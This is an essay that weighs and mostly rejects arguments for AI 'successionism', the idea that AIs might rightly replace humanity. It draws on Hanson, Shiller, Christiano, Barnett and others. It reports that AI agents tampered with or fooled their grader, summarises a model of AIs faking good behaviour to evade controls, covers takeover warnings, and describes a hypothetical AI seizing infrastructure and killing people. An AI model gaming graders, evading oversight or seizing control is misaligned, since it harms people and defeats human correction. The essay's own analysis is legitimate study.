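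The physics supports much less than e/acc needs. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* points out that the equation favours a path over its own reversal, but not necessarily over a completely different path. According to the LessWrong post, dissipation is only one of four terms in England's fuller equation, and the others depend on chemical details that nobody could calculate for a whole planet. The theory also applies to systems with an external energy source, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has none. England himself was cautious. In 2015 he said that dissipative adaptation should seem "too simple an idea to be true", according to a commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*.

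The post's best example is Mercury, which has no life but takes in and gives off between two-thirds and one and a half times as much solar energy as Earth. Its radius is 0.38 times Earth's, so the area it presents to the Sun is about 14% of Earth's, but the sunlight there is between 4.6 and 10.6 times as strong.

Mercury also shows why dissipation is a poor measure of value. If dissipating energy were what mattered, Mercury would be about as good as Earth, and a forest fire would be better than a forest. Jezos and bayeslord don't seem to believe this either. They assure readers that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, which is reassuring only to people who already care about consciousness. Moore had encountered the same thinking in the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who advised people to "conform to the laws of matter". And if the universe's supposed preference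 really were a law, it wouldn't need a movement to support it. The LessWrong post gives the example of a person thrown out of an aeroplane, who can't choose whether to obey gravity.

Jezos and bayeslord have a better argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They say central planners can't gather enough information to steer a complex society, so free experiment and competition will adapt better to new technology. That is a reasonable argument against some AI regulation, but it doesn't justify replacing humans, who would benefit little from a well-adapted civilisation that had no place for them.

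### Are AIs our descendants?

Robin Hanson's premise is that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", as he puts it in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He says that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He counts anything that codes for behaviour as a gene. On that definition, most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and AIs are now inheriting them. In a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he adds that evolved creatures are wary of even similar rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards even very different descendants.

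Readers of the post replied that Hanson was stretching the word "descendant" far beyond its biological meaning. His definition is very broad. He accepts that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles, they are technically your descendants, though not very valuable ones. He is open about using the word this way, and culture does evolve. But people's love for their children doesn't automatically extend to everything else that fits the definition.

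*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, objects that Hanson confuses two lines of inheritance, culture and DNA. In its view, people who protest that their families might die out are "one lineage complaining about competition with another lineage", and they aren't making an evolutionary mistake.

Even if Hanson is right about the word and about what selection favours, that doesn't tell anyone what to do. Selection would favour a man who donated to as many sperm banks as he could, but a man who doesn't donate hasn't done anything wrong. Natural selection doesn't approve or disapprove of anything, though Hanson writes that it "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation. He also says the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants", and AIs that displaced our grandchildren would do badly by that standard.

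A successionist also can't combine Hanson's premise with the Neanderthal precedent, because the Neanderthals faced rivals, and Hanson gives no reason to indulge AIs if they are our rivals too. He even concedes that once two kinds of descendant coexist, it might make sense to promote your own side. AI agents already work alongside people, so his case for indulgence may soon no longer apply.

### If we don't regret the Neanderthals

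A defender of AI succession can appeal to our own attitudes instead of to nature. Hardly anyone wishes that the Neanderthals had kept Europe to themselves. The defender can argue that if we think their replacement was acceptable, we have to accept our own, at least by successors who surpass us as much as we think we surpassed them. This consistency argument is much harder to answer than the others because it starts from a value judgement that most listeners seem to share, rather than trying to derive one from a fact.

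But being unable to regret something is different from thinking it was justified. In *Précis of The View from Here* (2016), a summary of his 2013 book, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace defines regret as preferring, on balance, that something had not happened, and affirmation as preferring that it did. He argues that loving a person unconditionally commits us to affirming whatever had to happen for that person to exist. In one of his examples, a young girl decides to have a child she can't properly look after, then comes to love the child and can't wish she had decided otherwise. Her decision was still wrong when she made it, and her love doesn't make it right in retrospect.

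Thomas Nagel's review of the book in the London Review of Books describes an even clearer case. A friend breaks a promise to drive you to the airport, you miss your flight, and the plane crashes with no survivors. You can't regret that your friend broke the promise, even though your friend should have kept it.

If the Neanderthals had kept Europe, different people would have met and had different children, and nobody alive today would exist, so of course we don't wish they had. The same reasoning applies to much worse events. Wallace thinks that if someone's ancestors met in a refugee camp, loving that person may commit us to affirming the war that sent them there, but nobody would conclude that the next war is acceptable. Nagel finds Wallace's position extravagant and suggests a "statute of limitations" on how far back our affirmations reach. If he is right, we needn't affirm anything that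 happened 40,000 years ago, and the consistency argument loses its first premise.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem concerns the same dependence of people on the past. J. David Velleman's *Persons in Prospect* gives the example of wasted resources. People in the 22nd century may have too little because of our waste. But if we had lived more frugally, different couples would have had different children, and the people who suffer from our waste would never have been born. So they can't say that we should have saved resources for them.

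It is hard to say that the Neanderthals' replacement did us a favour, because without it we would not have existed to be worse off. Likewise, if people decide not to build an AI successor, no successor misses out. But people alive today already exist, and AI would clearly harm them if it took their homes or their lives. Gradual change is harder to judge. If humanity dwindled over centuries because people freely chose to have no children, there might be no one with grounds for complaint, and an objection would have to rest on the value of humanity continuing.

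The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He is replying to Hanson, who asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't stop later values from drifting away from theirs. Carlsmith answers that basically everyone is glad that the process that made them didn't produce someone with different values. If we filled the future with beings devoted to maximising suffering, they would be glad too. So we can't tell a good replacement from a horrible one by whether the winners are glad it happened.

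The fact that Neanderthals can't object doesn't show that replacing them was acceptable, either. Wallace discusses an imagined version of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the South Seas. Wallace thinks this Gauguin should remain torn about his choice, however much he values his art, because the people he wronged are still there and still have a claim on him. Neanderthals can no longer make any claim on us, which may be part of why their disappearance troubles us so little, but the people whom AI might replace are alive now and can.

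A Neanderthal who understood what was coming would have had good reason to resist. She had children, companions and a valley she knew, and hearing that the newcomers' distant descendants would be happy with the result would not have changed that. We can be glad that Homo sapiens replaced the Neanderthals and still think that she would have been right to resist. Humans would be in her position under AI succession, so consistency gives us the same reasons to resist. Other considerations could outweigh those reasons, but a successionist who says so needs to argue that the successors would be worth it.

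### What if nobody can stop it?

Even if Sutton is right that AI succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it welcome, just as the inevitability of ageing doesn't make ageing welcome. Inevitability does make some moral difference, because nobody has a duty to prevent something that nobody can prevent. But people can still prepare, as they do when they board up windows and move hospital patients inland before a hurricane. They may also be able to influence when succession comes and what happens to them afterwards.

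The Victorians also debated this. Huxley said that society makes ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process. The critic Leslie Stephen replied the same year in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, worrying that humanity "may get the worst of it". He called this a fear, and fearing that we will lose to the cosmic process is no reason to support it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with many successionists that competition favors AIs over humans, but he thinks people should resist it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that companies and armies will hand more and more decisions to AI because rivals who don't will fall behind. An AI told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will tend to do better and spread. Over many generations, which for software could pass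 in minutes, the most influential AIs would be selfish. Hendrycks wants people to counteract this by designing AIs' motivations carefully, restricting what AIs can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao use a mathematical model to ask when natural selection would favour AIs that help people. In the model, an aligned AI spends some of its resources on serving humans, which leaves it fewer for copying itself, while a self-directed AI spends everything on copying itself. But AIs that share the same software and infrastructure can all fail at once, and if humans then restore the ones that helped them, selection can still favour helping.

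The insurance depends on two conditions: humans must be able to tell which AIs have helped them, and AIs must need human help to recover. If humans' accuracy falls below a certain level, selection favours not helping at all. The same happens if AIs become good enough at restoring themselves, even when human judgement is perfect. Humans may also stop checking AIs, since it takes a lot of work and people who leave it to others still benefit.

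Some helpfulness doesn't guarantee human survival either, because selection can favour AIs that help people too little to stop human numbers from falling. Once AIs can grow without human help, a decline in human numbers can reinforce itself, because fewer humans can restore fewer AIs, so AIs gain less from helping people. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, the same feedback can protect humans, because a shrinking human population weakens the AIs too. Under the model's assumptions, such AIs never drive humans to extinction.

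Strict control can backfire. Lo and Zhao find that penalties that are too weak don't deter self-directed AIs, while very strong ones can make it more advantageous to fake good behaviour or evade the controls. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Even when control works, the good behaviour can fade after the restrictions end unless people keep rewarding it.

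The model greatly simplifies how human populations grow, so its thresholds aren't forecasts. But it undermines the idea that natural selection makes the end of humanity inevitable, since the same process leads to coexistence under some conditions and human decline under others. People can still affect several of those conditions, including how well they evaluate AI systems and how far they let those systems maintain and copy themselves. Lo and Zhao warn that this influence may not last, which is a reason to use it soon.

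## Could an AI successor be worth making way for on other grounds?

A successionist can set aside evolution and the Neanderthals and argue instead from the value of AI minds. If future AIs could live far better lives than humans do, perhaps humans should make way for them, much as parents make sacrifices for their children. This argument depends on what the AIs would be like, what they would do with the world, and what would happen to the people already in it.

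### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella has built a podcast, a set of essays and a symposium around this idea. Sutner quotes his definition of a worthy successor in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*: an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other three, which is doubtful, since a chess champion's pain doesn't matter more than anyone else's. But Faggella also wants the successor to be conscious and to keep expanding what he calls "potentia", roughly all the powers that living things use to survive and act.

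Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium that Faggella hosted at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that influence US policy on AI. Faggella asked them to think of consciousness as a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and of humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He then asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and create kinds of bliss and moral value beyond human imagination.

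The torch image makes replacement look gentler than it would be. A torch can light another and keep burning, so the image gives no reason to put the first one out. Replacement also wouldn't move anybody's consciousness into the AI; it would end existing minds and create new ones.

Faggella told Sutner that humanity would probably "fade out" fairly soon after AI reached human-level generality. He doubted that people would have much control over this, but hoped they could arrange "a nice way of bowing out". If he is right that people will have little control, they may not be able to ensure that the successor is worthy either.

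Others at the symposium were less demanding than their host. A biologist wanted humans to merge with AI and accepted that only a select group would make it through. A researcher at a major AI company told Vox's reporter that he was fine with no humans surviving, because AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would live on. But a library also preserves human text, and few people would call an empty planet with a library a success. The future he accepted would keep a record of human experience without the experience itself, which Faggella called precious.

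Robin Hanson has proposed adaptiveness as another criterion. In Faggella's podcast episode *Robin Hanson*, he warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. Adaptiveness may well decide who survives, but it doesn't by itself make a successor worth making way for, since Huxley's lichens would be adaptive too.

### Shiller's argument

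The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the academic version in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument has four main premises:

1. Humans will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, love and the capacity for happiness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
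3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if doing so changes who those future beings are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support better lives if people devoted them to artificial beings.

Shiller concludes that once such beings are possible, humans should engineer their own extinction and leave the resources to them. He rules out force and suicide. Humanity could instead shrink over generations until it died out, and the last people would have their artificial offspring for company. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty. He says people may have a right to have human children, but making way would be the "good and decent thing" to do.

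Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with a principle most people accept, that we shouldn't enrich ourselves by making future generations much worse off. In both cases, as in Parfit's non-identity problem, the choice is between different future people, some happier than others. He argues that if it is wrong to choose the worse future for a small gain, there must also be reason to choose a better one at a small sacrifice.

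That reasoning is strong, but it depends heavily on the phrase "comparatively low cost". Many people work on things they will never see finished, and they hope for grandchildren. The loss of all that might be very serious even if nobody died early. Shiller would presumably answer that artificial offspring could finish the work and take up the hopes, and that might be enough for some people.

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection gives life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections made their lives better, and that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by luck. The second is that people could improve themselves instead. He replies that starting afresh would probably be easier and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add valuable variety to the world. He thinks artificial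 beings could be more varied, and that a few small human communities would preserve whatever was valuable about the species.

Artificial beings would by definition not be natural, but Shiller calls it ad hoc to treat naturalness as a great virtue. He is right, because it is a fallacy to infer that something is good from its being natural, whether successionists or their opponents do it. People who want humanity to continue need a better reason than that humans are natural.

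### Christiano on good successors

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots on human feedback, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He set aside what would happen to people on Earth and asked whether we would be happy with what the AI did with the rest of the universe. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor has to be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI.

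Christiano then separated two properties that people easily confuse. An AI may be a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, or it may have preferences that would make the world good if it satisfied them. The second property matters more in choosing a successor, because a conscious AI that could suffer would deserve kind treatment but might still want to fill the galaxies with something worthless. Similarly, we accept that prisoners deserve decent treatment without concluding that they should run the country.

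He thought people sympathised with AIs too readily because they pictured them as children. He considered it just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Companies will also be able to build AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and anyone who doubts them may look like a monster. He also acknowledged that humans might be cruel to AIs that deserved compassion.

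He nevertheless disagreed with colleagues who thought that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His argument begins with the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him because he would want their help if he were in their place, and he feels much the same about aliens. An unaligned AI could be like an alien civilisation that arrives after us. Someone who took the golden rule seriously might hand control to it rather than run a large risk of extinction.

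To develop this idea, Christiano imagined a deliberately far-fetched way of building AI. People simulate the evolution of life until a civilisation slightly less mature than ours appears, then reveal the real world to it and hand over control. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own planet and continue on another, inside someone else's simulation, and all of them would avoid the 10% risk of extinction.

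Selfish civilisations could spoil the exchange by accepting new planets while keeping their own. Christiano proposed testing the simulated civilisation first and handing over a planet only if it would do the same for others. He added that we ourselves may be in a simulation and taking this test, in which case generosity could get us out.

Readers pointed out that the test would be difficult. A generous civilisation must pass control only to others that are also generous, so testing one means predicting whom it would test and how. Predicting the behaviour of aliens without simulating everything they do might be as hard as aligning an AI. The argument also works best when the successor arose much as we did, unlike a chatbot that a company trains to be useful. Christiano showed at most that some unaligned AI could be a good successor.

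Another reader asked whether a good successor would just be an aligned AI. Much of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Christiano calls an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its operators want, so an AI with admirable goals of its own would count as unaligned.

He still strongly preferred to build an aligned AI. Humans who keep control can think longer and hand over later if they still want to, but they couldn't reverse a handover. A good unaligned successor was his "plan B". If forced to guess, he would have said such AIs might recover about 25% of the value lost by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90%.

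Eight years later he was much more worried that people would lose the choice. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He feared that once AI systems could do all AI research, each improvement would speed up the next by producing more and better automated researchers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as expecting people to permanently lose control of superintelligence built "without more robust alignment", in which case "most people could die". *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in a Toronto lecture that November, he suggested AI might try to take over within three years.

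These warnings are consistent with what he wrote in 2018. Plan B requires somebody to work out which unaligned AIs would be good and then choose one, but a company that loses control of its AI hasn't made that choice and gets whichever one it happened to build.

### Would an unaligned AI do any worse than humans?

Matthew Barnett made a bolder case in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He considered unaligned AI from the perspective of total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. Many effective altruists assume an unaligned future would be nearly worthless. Barnett suspects they are picturing a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips, when real unaligned AIs might have much less alien preferences.

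He also thinks people overestimate how good a human-controlled future would be by utilitarian standards. Few humans are trying to maximise total well-being, so that future would also fall far short of the utilitarian ideal. He sees no clear reason why unaligned AIs should be less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. He concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for a total utilitarian and could plausibly be neutral.

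Barnett argues that unaligned AIs might be more conscious than humans, or more inclined to promote well-being, which could offset doubt about whether they are conscious at all. Suppose a sceptic is certain that humans are conscious but puts the chance that unaligned AIs are at 70%. If conscious AIs would produce 1.5 times as much well-being as humans (an invented figure), the unaligned future would have an expected value of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, against 1 for the human one.

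A critic in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replied that people who reflected for a long time would probably become more altruistic. The critic also doubted that most future minds would be by-products of economic activity. If most future well-being comes from deliberate efforts to create good lives, even a small minority of altruists could matter more than the whole economy. Some humans already want to create such lives, but an AI population might include no one who does. Christiano made a related point in 2018, doubting that AIs pursuing other goals would create much value by accident.

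The critic conceded that these points don't make "a clear and strong case" against the value of unaligned AI. So Barnett may be right that utilitarians have been too confident. But being unsure which of two futures is better is a poor reason to choose the irreversible one. Barnett accepts that alignment is much more clearly beneficial if we care, as nearly everyone does, about humanity's survival or the people alive now.

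### Consciousness, control and consent

Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI is conscious. Shiller calls this doubt "very reasonable" but points out that it doesn't affect the moral question, because better science might one day resolve it. He is right that uncertainty can't refute his claim, which is only about AIs that are conscious. But it counts heavily against acting on that claim today, because making way for AIs with a 70% chance of being conscious would leave a 30% chance of a universe with nobody in it to enjoy anything.

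Uncertainty is also a problem for people who want to keep control. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if AIs deserve moral consideration, it would be extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and letting unaligned ones threaten humanity. A successionist could say that permanent human control might therefore mean oppressing billions of conscious minds. That would be a serious wrong, and the risk of it is a good reason to be careful about creating such minds at all. But even if we owe AIs decent treatment, it doesn't follow that we have to make way for them.

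Shiller's first two premises also assume that engineers can give artificial minds whatever character they choose. Christiano recently warned that they can't yet do so reliably. If they learn how, they could also build happy, kind AIs that want humans to flourish alongside them, which would make replacement much less urgent. Shiller could still argue that humans use up resources that would support better lives elsewhere, but he would then be asking existing people to give up their future for the sake of beings who need never exist.

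Most people would refuse to make way for AI successors, and taking the world from them by force would wrong them even if the successors were wonderful. Shiller avoids this objection by ruling out force, but people could still be replaced without their consent. AIs could legally outbid them for land and energy, and people who could no longer afford to raise children would not have chosen extinction.

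Genuine consent is easier to imagine for individuals. One defender of succession describes a person who, after decades with a wise and compassionate AI, would rather have it as an heir than have children. People can already make that kind of choice by not having a family and leaving their money to a cause. But neither they nor an AI company can make it for everyone else.

### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

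Larry Page's word "speciesist" implies that preferring humans is like preferring one's own race, and Shiller makes the same comparison. The philosopher Bernard Williams answered it in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He observed that racists seldom treat skin colour as a reason in itself, and usually invent false claims about intelligence or character to justify themselves. "She's a human being" works as a reason without any such claims. Williams also denied that there is a cosmic point of view from which humans could turn out to be unimportant. In his view, human ethics starts from the fact that humans matter to humans.

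Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who arrive on Earth and conclude, after a fair look at the evidence, that the world would be better without us. If some humans agreed and wanted to help, he thought the right question to ask them would be which side they were on.

Vox's reporter similarly replies to the successionists that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This answers the argument that succession would be good for the universe well, but it answers the argument that succession would be good for the AIs less well, because a conscious AI's life would be valuable to the AI.

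Other opponents of succession defend partiality without relying on Williams's philosophy. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery has argued against successionism on X and Substack. A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 imagines someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of every quality you can name. You would be right to suspect a loss even if you couldn't say exactly what it was. The critic recommends a certain territoriality, in which people may protect their own lives and families without first proving that this is best for the universe.

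Readers objected that a cleverer designer could make a better forest, with giant trees and no mosquitoes. They also pointed out that territoriality can justify anyone's claim. The founders of AI companies could claim the same right to pursue their goals, and so could an AI that wanted the whole galaxy. One reader felt no more attachment to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs.

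Partiality needs limits, then, as it does in a family. Parents may spend their money on their own child instead of a more talented stranger, but they may not rob the stranger. Similarly, humans may refuse to hand over the world to AIs that would enjoy it more, but they may not torture AIs that can suffer. AIs and the companies that build them also have a duty not to rob others. Attachment to the distant future of the species is more a matter of taste, and someone who lacks it isn't making a mistake but still has no right to give away everybody else's future.

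### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to explain why successionism spreads. Many AI developers want to think of themselves as good, yet they are speeding up AI development despite knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They may also dread extinction, feel sad about becoming obsolete, want to be on the winning side and believe that technology generally makes life better. In Kulveit's account, a story in which AI replaces humanity as a noble next step relieves all these tensions. He adds that chatbots can spread milder versions, since talk of partnership and cosmic evolution helps them win people's sympathy.

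Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but his explanation of why people believe it doesn't show whether it is true, and he deliberately leaves that question aside. People can believe true things because they find them comforting. One reader remarked that the fear of AI could be explained in a similar way, since it lets believers feel that they know a momentous secret. Kulveit's explanation is most useful to people at AI companies who find successionism persuasive, because they have an unusually strong motive to stop checking the argument.

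### Two successors

Imagine that after generations of research, people have excellent evidence that certain AIs are conscious, enjoy their lives and care about others. Everyone has had a real chance to say no. Anyone who wants to keep living as a human can do so safely, and over several centuries most people choose to leave the larger decisions to the AIs.

One hypothetical successor is an AI that experiences nothing. It seizes power stations and weapons, kills the people who resist, lets the rest starve, and covers the Earth in machinery for a goal that nobody wanted.

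Shiller's argument could support something like the first future but rules out the second, in which Faggella's flame would go out. The second future contains no well-being on Barnett's utilitarian accounting. Someone who values human control for its own sake might reject even the first, but would surely consider the second far worse.

Value and consent can also occur separately. A conscious and kind AI might take over by force because it was sure it knew best, and it would wrong the people it overpowered. Or people might willingly hand the world to an AI that only seemed conscious, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake. In all four futures a more capable intelligence takes over from a less capable one, so a successionist could call any of them "the next step in evolution", but that description alone isn't enough to tell which of them to accept.
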